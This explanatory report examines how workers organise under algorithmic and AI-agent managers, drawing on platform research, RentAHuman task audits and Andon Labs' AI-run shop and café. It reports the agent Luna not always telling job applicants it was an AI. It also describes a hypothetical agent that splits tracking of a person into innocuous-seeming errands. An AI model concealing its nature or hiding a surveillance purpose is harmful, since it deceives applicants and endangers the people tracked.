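# Collective action by workers managed by algorithms and AI agents

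## What does it mean to be managed by software or by an AI agent?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, setting pay, and monitoring, rating and dismissing workers. It developed on platforms, companies such as Uber and Deliveroo whose app or website matches workers with paid tasks and sets the rules for the work. People who work through platforms are called gig workers. They are paid by the task, and the platform usually classes them as self-employed. Employers of ordinary staff now use similar software. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe systems that allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend discipline.

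Since early 2026, a newer arrangement has existed alongside this one, in which some AI agents hire people for errands that software cannot run. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. It acts for a principal, the person or firm whose goal it pursues. The arrangement is agentic management when the agent, rather than a platform's fixed or learned rules, decides what to ask of workers and how to judge them.

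Workers have responded to algorithmic management with strikes, lawsuits, union agreements and companies of their own. There is plenty of evidence on how well these work for platforms, but very little for AI agents, because few people have worked for one.

### One shift on a delivery app

A courier who delivers meals through Just Eat in a British town starts dealing with the software well before the first order, when booking a "run", a block of working time. Just Eat's *Courier Run Basics* explains that a delivery zone turns grey on the map once it has enough couriers, and advises couriers to confirm a run 48 hours ahead. The courier switches on GPS at the start of the run. A supervisor would once have scheduled this work with a rota.

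The software assigns work one order at a time. Just Eat's *Getting Matched with Offers* lists time, distance from the restaurant and acceptance rate among the factors behind each match. The offer on the courier's phone shows the pickup and delivery addresses, the estimated distance and the pay, which the software sets. The courier can accept or decline the job at that price. Many platforms use dynamic pay, which an algorithm sets separately for each job and sometimes for each worker, so couriers have no fixed rates to check it against. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 gig workers in India and 21 other stakeholders, and reports accounts of companies changing rates unilaterally and imposing penalties that could wipe out a week's income.

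The courier is free to refuse, but the offer screen shows the courier's current acceptance rate, and Just Eat recommends keeping that rate high for the best chance of quick offers. Refusing may therefore mean slower offers later, even though nobody has ordered the courier to accept. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) draws on research by the campaign group Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, where drivers took rides they thought unsafe because turning them down could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

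Platforms monitor couriers by counting their refusals and tracking their location through the phone's GPS. Some Indian platforms also require a selfie to check that the account holder is the person doing the work.

Couriers are rated after the drop-off. According to Uber's *Couriers delivery rating from restaurants and customers, explained*, the score is based on the last 100 thumbs up or down from restaurant staff and customers. Each rating therefore makes up one percent of the score, and a bad one counts until 100 newer ones have replaced it. Uber has left the appraisal to strangers, who may well blame the courier for a slow kitchen.

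Platforms dismiss workers by suspending or closing their accounts, which is called deactivation. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group later cleared their names. The survey covers one state and was run by a campaigning organisation, so the exact share may differ elsewhere. Complaints about what happens after a penalty or deactivation are common in India too, where workers told Kumar and Narayanan that chat support failed them and that they wanted a human to take over within a fixed time.

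Those workers also believed that people at the company were making the decisions about their work. They were partly right, since people choose the factors and the penalties, and software applies them to each order. This matters for collective action because the company that wrote the rules could change them.

### The same steps with an AI agent in charge

Suppose a drinks company asks an AI agent to find out whether ten shops are displaying its new bottle. The agent cannot visit the shops, but it can hire people to do so through RentAHuman, a website that drew press attention in early 2026 for offering agents this service.

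The agent first turns the goal into a task a stranger can do, such as photographing a shelf in a particular shop by Friday for a set fee. This both assigns the work and sets the pay. The agent then picks a person. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta, 2026) describes an interface through which software can search the site's workers by skill, location and rate and then make a booking. A third party holds the payment in escrow until the job is complete. The worker sends in the photograph and the agent checks it against the request. According to HCAMag's *AI's latest side hustle*, an agent can validate completion itself before it releases the money. Humans are still involved at the start because they set up the agent, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* points out.

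When an AI agent books a worker for a task, rating and dismissal play almost no part. The agent controls the worker mostly by requiring proof. If it rejects a photograph, it can withhold payment and book someone else next time. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task advertisements, nearly all from RentAHuman, as they stood on 31 May 2026. Of these, 37.1% required a photograph, 30.9% required proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required the use of an outside account, such as a post under the worker's own name. About a fifth required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions.

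These figures describe advertisements, and more than half of the 779 were marked as cancelled. Going by the site's own metadata, most RentAHuman listings in May 2026 came from people, despite its reputation for AI bosses. Only 72 listings were labelled as having an agent or bot as the requester, against 676 labelled human. The labels come from users or the platforms, and they are unchecked.

An agent could also manage staff inside a firm. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) sets out a design for a "Manager Agent" that breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to people and AI systems by skill, monitors progress and adapts the plan. A few small workplaces now have an agent in charge.

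The most important difference for collective action is how many workers one decision covers. Just Eat's matching factors apply to every courier in the zone. Two couriers may see different sums for similar trips, but the same company's system produced both, so they can start to work out how by pooling their screenshots. An AI agent decides case by case for its principal. Two people who photograph shelves on consecutive days may be working for different agents with different principals, pay and standards for an acceptable picture. If they compared notes, they might find no common rule to object to.

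The distinction is not entirely clear, because RentAHuman is itself a platform. It has its own terms and payment system, and workers could press it over these as they would press Uber. But RentAHuman does not decide whether the shelf photograph is good enough.

Agents also make it easier to hide what the work is for. A commentary on the legal news site JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), imagines an agent that splits the tracking of one person into small errands for separate workers, one of whom only notes which car is parked outside an address at night. Only the agent and whoever it acts for would know the purpose of the errands, whereas a food courier knows that the job is to deliver a meal.

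### How many people work this way

*Working without Borders*, a World Bank study (Datta and Chen, 2023), estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. The upper figure is the largest in circulation. The lower one is an estimate of unique registered workers, based on web scraping and website traffic. The upper one comes from a web survey in 17 countries and includes everyone who does online gig work on the side. The survey puts the number who do it as their main activity at 132.5 million. Both ends of the range cover only online work, such as data entry, design and translation, so they exclude couriers and drivers.

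Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. EU institutions first published that number as a forecast for 2025, so it is best read as approximate. Kumar and Narayanan quote figures from an Indian government think tank, which counted about 7.7 million gig workers in India in 2020–21 and expects 23.5 million by 2029–30.

It is harder to say how common algorithmic management is in ordinary workplaces, because the answer depends on what counts. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) summarises a Eurobarometer poll from October 2026, which found that 42% of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" firms use AI or algorithmic management. That figure includes firms that use chatbots for customers, and customer service was the most common use. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in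 workforce decisions falters* (2026), 36% of the firms that use these tools monitor performance with them, or roughly 15% of all the firms in the poll. Firms described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports much higher numbers. The share of managers whose firms use at least one tool was 90% in the United States, 79% on average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But a firm counts if it has any one of 15 uses, which range from allocating schedules to keeping a leaderboard and include merely collecting data on workers. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and only 35% had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, just 14% had tools that sanction poor performance.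 So the full set of tools used on the courier is uncommon in conventional European firms. It is more common in the United States, where more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses.

In a survey of more than 70,000 EU workers published by the European Commission (2025), 37% said that employers use AI and other tools to track working hours. No comparable count exists for agentic management. The closest is those 72 listings, which came from 20 displayed names.

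### Ways of acting together

Workers under an automated manager have the same basic options as other workers. They can strike, which on an app means logging off together. They can stay logged on and agree to refuse certain jobs, such as every order under £4. If they have an organisation to represent them, they can try collective bargaining, which means negotiating a binding agreement with the platform or employer. They can bring a legal claim over their status, pay or data. Or they can set up a platform cooperative, which is owned and governed by the people who work through it.

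These options need very different numbers of people. One worker with a good lawyer can win a ruling that helps thousands, but a strike needs many workers to take part.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why actions that need many participants so often fail. Suppose a one-night strike costs each courier £60 in lost earnings and would raise everyone's pay by £10 a week. If they all strike, the raise makes up for the lost earnings in six weeks. But a courier who works that night keeps the £60 and still gets the raise, and one person's absence from a strike of several hundred hardly changes the odds of winning. Every courier therefore has a reason to stay logged on. This is free riding, which means benefiting from what a group wins without helping to win it. Olson thought that large groups overcome it only with something extra, such as compulsory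 membership or benefits that only members get, whereas small groups can sometimes manage without.

Another economist, Albert Hirschman, asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. One person can leave with little effort, but voice takes time and also benefits people who kept quiet, so free riding weakens it. Easy exit can weaken voice further when the people who would have complained loudest leave first.

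Exit is easy in gig work, since a courier can delete the app. But it is a weak threat where there is labour oversupply, meaning more workers than tasks, because someone else will take the next order. That leaves workers with collective voice, their organised power to learn about, object to and change how they are managed.

### Employee or self-employed

Whether workers may bargain collectively often depends on whether the law classes them as employees or self-employed. An employee works under an employer's direction and in return usually gets a minimum wage, sick pay and the right to bargain through a union. A self-employed person counts as a business selling a service. Competition law forbids businesses to fix prices together, so a joint pay demand from self-employed couriers can look like price-fixing. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act, which protects union organising,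 excludes independent contractors. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that exempt collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone through platforms from competition law. The guidelines remove the threat of a fine but do not oblige platforms to negotiate.

The Commission estimates, Simet and Bacciarelli write, that companies misclassify one platform worker in five as an independent contractor. Their earlier article, *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy* (2026), describes how companies manage people closely through software while disclaiming responsibility for them by contract. Courts can look past the contract, as Spain's Supreme Court did in 2020 when it ruled that riders for the delivery app Glovo were employees. The Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. A 2024 EU directive creates a presumption of employment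 where a platform controls the work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted a global treaty on gig work in June 2026.

All of this assumes a company that can be taken to court as the employer. The person who photographs a shelf for an AI agent would first have to establish who their employer is. It cannot be the agent, since the law does not treat software as a person. The remaining candidates are the company that runs the website, which never considered the task its own, and the person or company the agent was acting for, who may not know that it hired anyone.

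## What happens when an AI agent hires and directs people?

The best-documented workplaces run by AI agents are a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that makes its money testing AI models on practical tasks, opened both in April 2026 and put an agent in charge of each. The shop's staff have the advantage of knowing who employs them, unlike someone hired through RentAHuman to photograph shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and, according to Fortune (2026), guarantees their pay and full legal protections.

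Most of the evidence about these workplaces comes from Andon Labs' own blog posts and interviews with its founders, and the company benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, treats the shop as a stunt that may still foreshadow what ordinary businesses will do.

### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits. It gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate card, internet access, a $100,000 budget and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and messages the staff on Slack, a workplace chat app. Customers order by picking up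 a telephone and talking to Luna.

Andon Labs has at least once replaced the model that judges its staff, who still answered to the name Luna. SFist (2026) reported in April that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. By December, a tablet on the counter, photographed for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, listed the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is far more capable.

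Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web quotes Luna as saying that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Human recruiters also leave out details that might put people off, but applicants can usually assume that their boss will be a person.

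Felix Johnson, the store lead, told a Bloomberg reporter that Luna first offered him $21 an hour and that he negotiated it up to $24, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. An earlier Andon Labs agent, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, was even easier to persuade, and office staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A confident employee can evidently win something from such a manager without colleagues' help, but a raise won this way goes only to the person who asked for it.

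Scheduling went badly from the start. The day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. Accounting Today also describes Luna deciding on a whim not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then reversing this after talking to the team. When Luna cancelled shifts at short notice, people at Andon Labs had to work out how to pay the affected workers, which nobody does for a courier whose app stops offering jobs.

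The staff also depended on the agent for permission to do ordinary things. Two members of a psychiatry department in Boston visited in June and tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, card or online payment because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

Luna's other errors mostly cost Andon Labs money. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It picked a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The shop had lost around $13,000 by the time Bloomberg visited in April. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which reported on the August dismissal, gave the remaining balance as $61,200.

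### The café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent in charge of the café, runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the advertisement, screened CVs, held phone interviews and made the offers, all without human help. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) describes a manager that handles everything from hiring to ordering supplies, while people make and serve the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

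Mona's purchasing shows how much an agent can miss without kitchen experience. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' post, reports that in the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

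The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf in full view of customers that displays the strangest things Mona has bought, including tinned tomatoes. The shelf is a joke and falls far short of an organised demand, but it is the clearest example from either workplace of staff acting together in response to their manager. They pooled what each of them had noticed and made it public.

### The dismissal of August 2026

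On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which the company believed no AI boss had done before.

Luna, the AI agent, wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

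The worker went on to arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts, and opened the shop 68 minutes late on one of them when working alone. Luna formally logged six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Andon Labs says the handbook had by then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The company regards this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over months and at acting unprompted.

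Accounts of how Luna handled the lateness in the meantime differ somewhat. The Next Web and Ynetnews describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes an agent that routinely forgave it. Both may be true, since Luna could have issued warnings without ever applying the penalty its handbook prescribes.

There were other complaints besides lateness. Barmann, drawing on Andon Labs' post, reports that the worker asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

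Andon Labs staff then told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines, and after that to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the handbook. According to Ynetnews, it first recommended the formal warning the handbook called for, and later recommended that the company part ways with the worker. Ynetnews does not explain why the recommendation changed.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant that a human had to deliver it. Luna then looked for a replacement, and Andon Labs thought it moved too fast. The candidate Luna recommended was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first interview.

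### Who was in charge?

Andon Labs was in charge on every point that mattered to the worker's job. Luna, the agent, wrote the rule, but the company's staff noticed that nobody was applying it, raised the possibility of dismissal, approved the result and told the worker. They also asked Luna to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". An employee asked this by the owner can probably guess the answer the owner expects, and language models tend to pick up such hints too. Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna had needed a nudge.

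One argument for giving Luna more of the responsibility is that it could have stuck with the warning, as its first answer suggests. Another is that when Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict while weaker ones hesitated, which suggests the verdict wasn't just a quirk of one model. But if the replays included the company's question, they measured how models respond once an employer has voiced doubts about someone. Replaying the same months of lateness without the question would test whether any model dismisses a worker on its own initiative.

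Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that the company steps in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. In this case, though, Luna had been doing nothing, which was neither illegal nor unethical, and the company's prompt moved it towards dismissal. Human oversight of an AI manager serves whoever does the overseeing, here the employer, so it does not necessarily protect staff.

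*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, describes much the same division of labour. In its account, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and refers strategic uncertainties to "the Board". An agent's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence, but this one fits the record of the dismissal, in which Luna ran the rota and people above it decided whether someone kept the job.

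After the agent lost the handbook, the worker faced few consequences for lateness for months, and then the written rule came back. Labour arbitrators in the United States generally expect an employer that has let a rule lapse to tell staff before enforcing it again. A human manager who ignores a rule usually knows it exists, and staff can ask where they stand. An agent that has lost the rule cannot tell them that it might return.

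Petersson has warned that AI companies are training models to be "more ruthless", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replays are better evidence for this than the dismissal. The dismissal is poor evidence because, by his own account, a human boss would have acted much sooner. If stronger models are quicker to dismiss people, an upgrade could make a lenient AI manager strict.

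### What workers think of an AI manager

After the dismissal, a part-time employee who had been at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", at least partly because the supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The firing had not unsettled this employee, who had found the former colleague unreliable and odd to work with. Luna's failure to make money was more of a worry. Felix Johnson also thought Luna was a decent boss, though he had concerns about AI's energy use and its effect on society. With Luna's approval, he had started a scheme for local artists to display their paintings in the shop.

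Ynetnews, by contrast, reports that employees described answering to an algorithmic boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting". The article does not name these employees or give their number, and Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires. The Star, The Next Web, Barmann and Ynetnews do not quote the person who lost the job.

The two reactions are compatible. Someone can enjoy a job with little supervision and still find it degrading to take orders from software. The staff are also self-selected, because anyone who found the idea intolerable could have turned down the job if they knew an AI agent was offering it.

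Experiments with larger groups suggest that whether people object depends on the decision. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked participants to judge descriptions of four management decisions in imaginary workplaces, telling some that a person had made the decisions and others that an algorithm had. Participants found the two equally fair and trustworthy for assigning and scheduling work. For hiring and evaluating performance, they thought the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. At Andon Market, however, Luna did scheduling badly, although Lee's participants trusted algorithms with it as much as they trusted people.

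People may also be more willing to disobey an AI than a human. In four experiments reported in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023), participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The paper's preferred explanation is that people see an AI as having less of a mind. The size of the gap may be different at work, where refusing an instruction is far riskier than in an experiment.

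A third design keeps the human manager and adds an AI stand-in. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied "manager clone agents", which are trained on a manager's messages and past decisions. They ran six workshops in which 23 managers and workers invented scenarios about such clones. Participants imagined clones that would attend meetings in the manager's place, pass on information, take over routine work or extend the manager's leadership to more people. They also foresaw harm to individuals, to relationships at work and to the organisation. These were expectations, as the participants were not working for a clone. An employee who receives a message from a clone may not know whether the manager has even seen it, whereas Luna's staff knew that software was writing to them.

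### Hiring strangers through RentAHuman

On RentAHuman, no company backs the worker with a contract as Andon Labs does. An agent can book someone directly or post a "bounty", a public advertisement that states the price, the number of places and the proof the agent will accept. People then apply. Humans can post bounties too.

YeckehZaare audited the bounties. Searches on 31 May 2026 returned 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a smaller rival, Human Pages. A third site, GoHireHumans, had no jobs then and only four in August. The count of 981 is incomplete because some searches failed, but it is still small for a site that made headlines. YeckehZaare then removed promotional posts, people's ads for their own services and entries with no task, which left 779.

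Two coders independently read every listing and answered 13 yes-or-no questions about it. Eleven were about whether the worker had to supply a particular kind of evidence, such as written text, a video, a purchase receipt or proof of location. The other two were about whether the task involved acting in the physical world, and whether it required work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. The coders counted a requirement only if the worker had to meet it to complete the task, so a place name mentioned in passing did not count as requiring proof of location. A third coder ruled on 873 of the 981 listings, including every one on which the first two disagreed.

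Of the 779 listings, 57.8% required written confirmation, the most common demand. Nearly half (48.5%) required physical action, 26.6% a video, 15.8% a public post, and 10.7% proof of location.

The coders also gave each listing a "Proof Burden Score" from 0 to 5, starting from the most demanding kind of proof in the listing. A bare acknowledgement scored 0, a private written account 1, a photograph 2, a video or proof of location 3, and proof of identity or repeated checks 4. The coders then added a point for each of three conditions: more than one kind of evidence, physical action combined with any proof, and public posting or the use of the worker's own account. They capped the total at 5.

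By this method, 438 listings (56.2%) scored 4 or 5, which YeckehZaare calls "severe", and 372 of those scored 5. Another 102 listings scored 0. The coders agreed about 90% of the time on whether a listing scored 4 or 5, so the result does not depend much on who did the coding.

It depends much more on the scale. In the earlier errand, photographing a bottle on a shop shelf, the photograph scores 2 points and the trip to the shop adds 1. If the agent also asks for a sentence describing the display, the listing reaches 4 and is classed as "severe", though few people would mind writing the sentence. YeckehZaare chose the points and the threshold without asking workers to rate the tasks, and presents the score only as a rough summary. The listings' specific demands are more informative. In 199 of the 438, the worker had to provide proof of identity to a requester who might be a stranger, a company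 or a piece of software.

The demands also varied widely. The 438 listings contained 154 different combinations of requirements, and the ten most common covered only about a third of the listings. A courier can learn an app's rules in a week and explain them to a new colleague, but someone who has completed one of these bounties knows little about what the next one will require.

The number of these listings that came from AI agents is much less certain. The 72 with an agent or bot label were posted under 20 names. The figures imply that one of those names posted 36 of them, and that it also posted 13 listings labelled as human. Half of the evidence about agents as employers on this market may therefore reflect one requester's habits.

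YeckehZaare found no clear difference in the overall scores, with 58.3% of the agent-labelled listings and 55.9% of the human-labelled ones scoring 4 or 5. The listings differed more in their individual requirements. Three-quarters of the agent-labelled listings required physical action, compared with 44.7% of the human-labelled ones, and 38.9% involved repeated checks, compared with 17.3%. However, when the most prolific name is removed, only 8.3% of the remaining agent-labelled listings involved repeated checks, which reverses the second difference.

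One pattern held up better. At least one of physical action, proof of location and repeated checks appeared in 75.0% of agent-labelled listings, compared with 55.3% of the other listings. The gap remained when YeckehZaare excluded posters whose names appeared under both labels. But YeckehZaare chose to combine those three features after seeing the data, and many of the agent-labelled listings were for research fieldwork, which nearly always requires someone to go somewhere. Without the fieldwork listings, the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. YeckehZaare therefore treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a new study.

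The most serious problem is that the labels are unchecked. YeckehZaare stresses that an agent label does not establish who designed the task, supervised it or judged the result. A person may have written a listing that an agent posted, or an agent may have written one that carries a person's name. The audit also covers only advertisements, so it cannot show whether anyone accepted these jobs, sent in the proof or was paid.

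## Why is it hard to organise under an automated manager, and how have workers done it?

Nearly all the evidence on organising under an automated manager comes from platforms and warehouses, and few workers there have ever protested together. In *Resilience through resistance*, Williams and Rani (2026) bring together surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), where they both work. About 8.9% of the app-based taxi drivers and 3.4% of the delivery workers surveyed had joined a protest, a demonstration or a collective log-off. Interviewers found the drivers at petrol stations, malls and taxi stands, so the samples are not random.

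These averages hide wide differences between countries. A third of the taxi drivers surveyed in Morocco had joined a group action, as had 28.6% in Chile, compared with 0.5% in Mexico and none in Uganda. Ride-hailing apps work much the same way in all these countries, so the software can't be the only reason for the differences.

### What gets in the way

Factory workers meet at the gate and in the canteen, where they learn who else is angry. Couriers deal mainly with restaurant staff, customers and an app, so they have fewer chances to do this. People who work online may never meet anyone else in their trade. In the ILO surveys, only 1% of freelancers and 5% of microtask workers, who do small online jobs such as labelling images, belonged to a union. But membership was also under 3% among app-based taxi drivers, who share streets and airport queues, so physical separation alone can't explain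 the low rates.

Workers who share a building can also find it hard to organise if they don't know each other. New Labor Forum's *It'll Take a Movement* (2021) describes a union campaign at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, which had opened during the pandemic and where few workers knew each other. Workers said the company used social distancing as an excuse to keep them further apart. The union relied on phone calls and Zoom instead of mass meetings, and it lost the 2021 vote by 1,798 to 738.

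Pay that differs from person to person makes it hard to agree on a demand. Couriers who all earn £4.50 an order can ask for £5, but couriers on dynamic pay first have to work out what they earn. Bonuses can vary too. Williams and Rani describe how Uber redesigned its American app in 2018 to set drivers individual challenges, so two drivers waiting on the same street may be working towards different targets. In one survey they cite, 43% of app-based drivers said constantly shifting requirements had made bonuses harder to earn. A driver who misses a bonus can't easily tell whether the company has raised the target for everybody, and a driver with an easier target has little reason to complain.

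Hidden rules also make it hard to organise, because workers can't ask a company to change a rule they can't describe. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers, some of whom had started the job without knowing how the company tracked them. One wondered how managers could know how many packages he had handled. Another assumed the computer recorded everything until she moved to a job carrying empty containers, noticed that nobody was scanning her badge, and learned from her manager that staff were entering the time by hand.

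Workers also fear losing their accounts. In the ILO surveys, 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers had had an account deactivated. A platform can punish a striker by closing the account over a low rating, and the worker will struggle to prove any connection to the strike. About two-thirds of the taxi and delivery workers who had joined a group action said they had not yet got what they wanted. Williams and Rani attribute this partly to weak bargaining power and partly to threats of deactivation and other penalties, which deter people from joining.

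Turnover weakens the case for striking even among people who would never free ride. In Plough's *Building Solidarity in Europe's Gig Economy* (2025), most food-delivery riders count their time in the job in months. In the earlier example, a strike costs each courier £60 and wins everyone £10 a week. A courier who expects to leave in a month would get back £40 at most, and so would lose money even if every colleague joined in and the strike succeeded. Organisers also have to keep finding new people, because those who have learned how to run a protest move on.

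Finally, a strike hurts a platform only if orders go undelivered, which is unlikely where there are more workers than the platform needs. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Uyghur Food Couriers* notes that migrant couriers in large Chinese cities may be unable to bargain by resisting, because platforms can easily hire replacements or attract newcomers with short-term benefits. Online freelancers compete with workers worldwide. Taxi drivers and couriers are in a stronger position because workers abroad cannot replace them. Williams and Rani cite their power to disrupt a city as one reason why collective agreements are more common in their trades.

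### How workers have found each other

Couriers can meet while they wait for late orders. Umney, Stuart and colleagues (2024) note in *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective* that militancy often follows from meeting in person, such as when riders gather outside restaurants. Tassinari and Maccarrone (2020) studied two groups of couriers, one in the UK and one in Italy, who built solidarity despite working apart under constant monitoring.

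Some unions now go to where workers wait. Mexico's National App Workers Union (UNTA) sets up "solidarity stands" where drivers gather. According to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026), members hand out water and sometimes tacos, and when they can afford it, they supply motorcycle oil and lubricate chains. Drivers who stop for the oil may stay to talk. The union also persuades local businesses to let drivers use the toilet or shelter from danger in what it calls "orange zones".

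After these meetings, workers keep talking in chat groups for the rest of the day. In the ILO surveys, 28.4% of taxi drivers and 33.3% of delivery workers belonged to a social media group about platform work, and roughly four in five of those members exchanged messages several times a week. They mostly discuss practical matters such as traffic, dangerous streets and how to reach a bonus. That is probably why the groups are useful in a dispute, since workers already open them every day and don't have to build a network when pay falls.

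Chat groups can also help workers understand hidden rules and variable pay. Williams and Rani describe beauty workers for Urban Company, an Indian home-services platform, who posted screenshots of their earnings from different zones to a WhatsApp group and used them to work out how the software set pay. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for microtasks, had no physical place to meet, but they used a site called Dynamo to organise letters to Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive. The campaign drew press coverage and achieved a modest win when Amazon changed its default payment method from cheques to direct deposit.

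A platform can also unite its workers by accident. When it cuts a rate or rewrites a bonus, thousands of people may have the same complaint at once. Simon Joyce, one of the researchers behind the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, made a related point when Arets interviewed him for *How and why does the platform worker protest?* (2024). He said drivers used to work for themselves or for small firms, and now they work through one big platform and share an opponent. A change only unites workers if they can see that it affected everyone, so rate cuts spread thinly across individual offers are much harder to organise against.

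Established unions contribute lawyers, money and paid staff who remain as riders come and go. Joyce's colleague Vera Trappmann told Arets that unions were involved in 30% of the protests in the index, initiating half of those and joining the other half later. She advises unions to listen to the informal groups first, and says that hiring platform workers has worked well for some unions.

### Station couriers and app couriers in China

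China's two big food-delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, each run two systems, which let the Harvard sociologist Ya-Wen Lei compare people who do the same job under different management. In what Lei calls a service platform, couriers belong to a station, with a fixed base, colleagues and a human supervisor. In what she calls a gig platform, couriers work only through the app, which assigns orders according to location and performance.

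According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lei's article *Delivering Solidarity* (2021) draws on fieldwork, 68 interviews and 87 instances of worker mobilisation, including strikes. Lei found that the app couriers protested more than the station couriers, although the obstacles above would suggest the reverse, since the station couriers had a workplace and knew each other.

In Lei's explanation, software creates plenty of complaints under both systems, but a station courier can take one to the supervisor in person and cite a labour contract. An app courier has nobody to argue with, and the contract allows the company to change rules and fees on its own. In Hirschman's terms, the supervisor gives each station courier a small amount of individual voice, which eases a grievance before it spreads. When the company cuts an app courier's fees, the courier can only put up with it, quit or find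 other people who are just as angry.

App couriers found each other in chat groups. A core of four or five people would typically form and meet for dinner after work. These leaders tended to work full time and earn more than most, so turnover affected them least and they had the most to gain from a better rate. Some had learned how to protest in factories. They recruited ten or so others to patrol the streets, and some of these attacked couriers who were still working or damaged their scooters. The violence was a brutal response to free riding and labour oversupply. The strikers also courted restaurant owners, who resented the platforms' fees, and some owners gave them free food. Several times, the companies at least partly backed down after a rule change set off protests.

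Zhao and Luo (2023), in *The Old Conflict in the New Economy?*, dispute the comparison. Lei's data came partly from news reports, which mostly cover large strikes. One of the two researchers worked as a courier in southern China for 18 months, and they interviewed 50 couriers and ten supervisors and managers. They recorded at least five strikes by station couriers in the area, none of which reached the news. Strikes of this kind are small and short, and the people in charge quickly cover them up. Liu and Friedman (2021), in *Resistance under the Radar*, also describe small, quiet strikes at Ele.me against the subcontractors who ran the couriers' stations.

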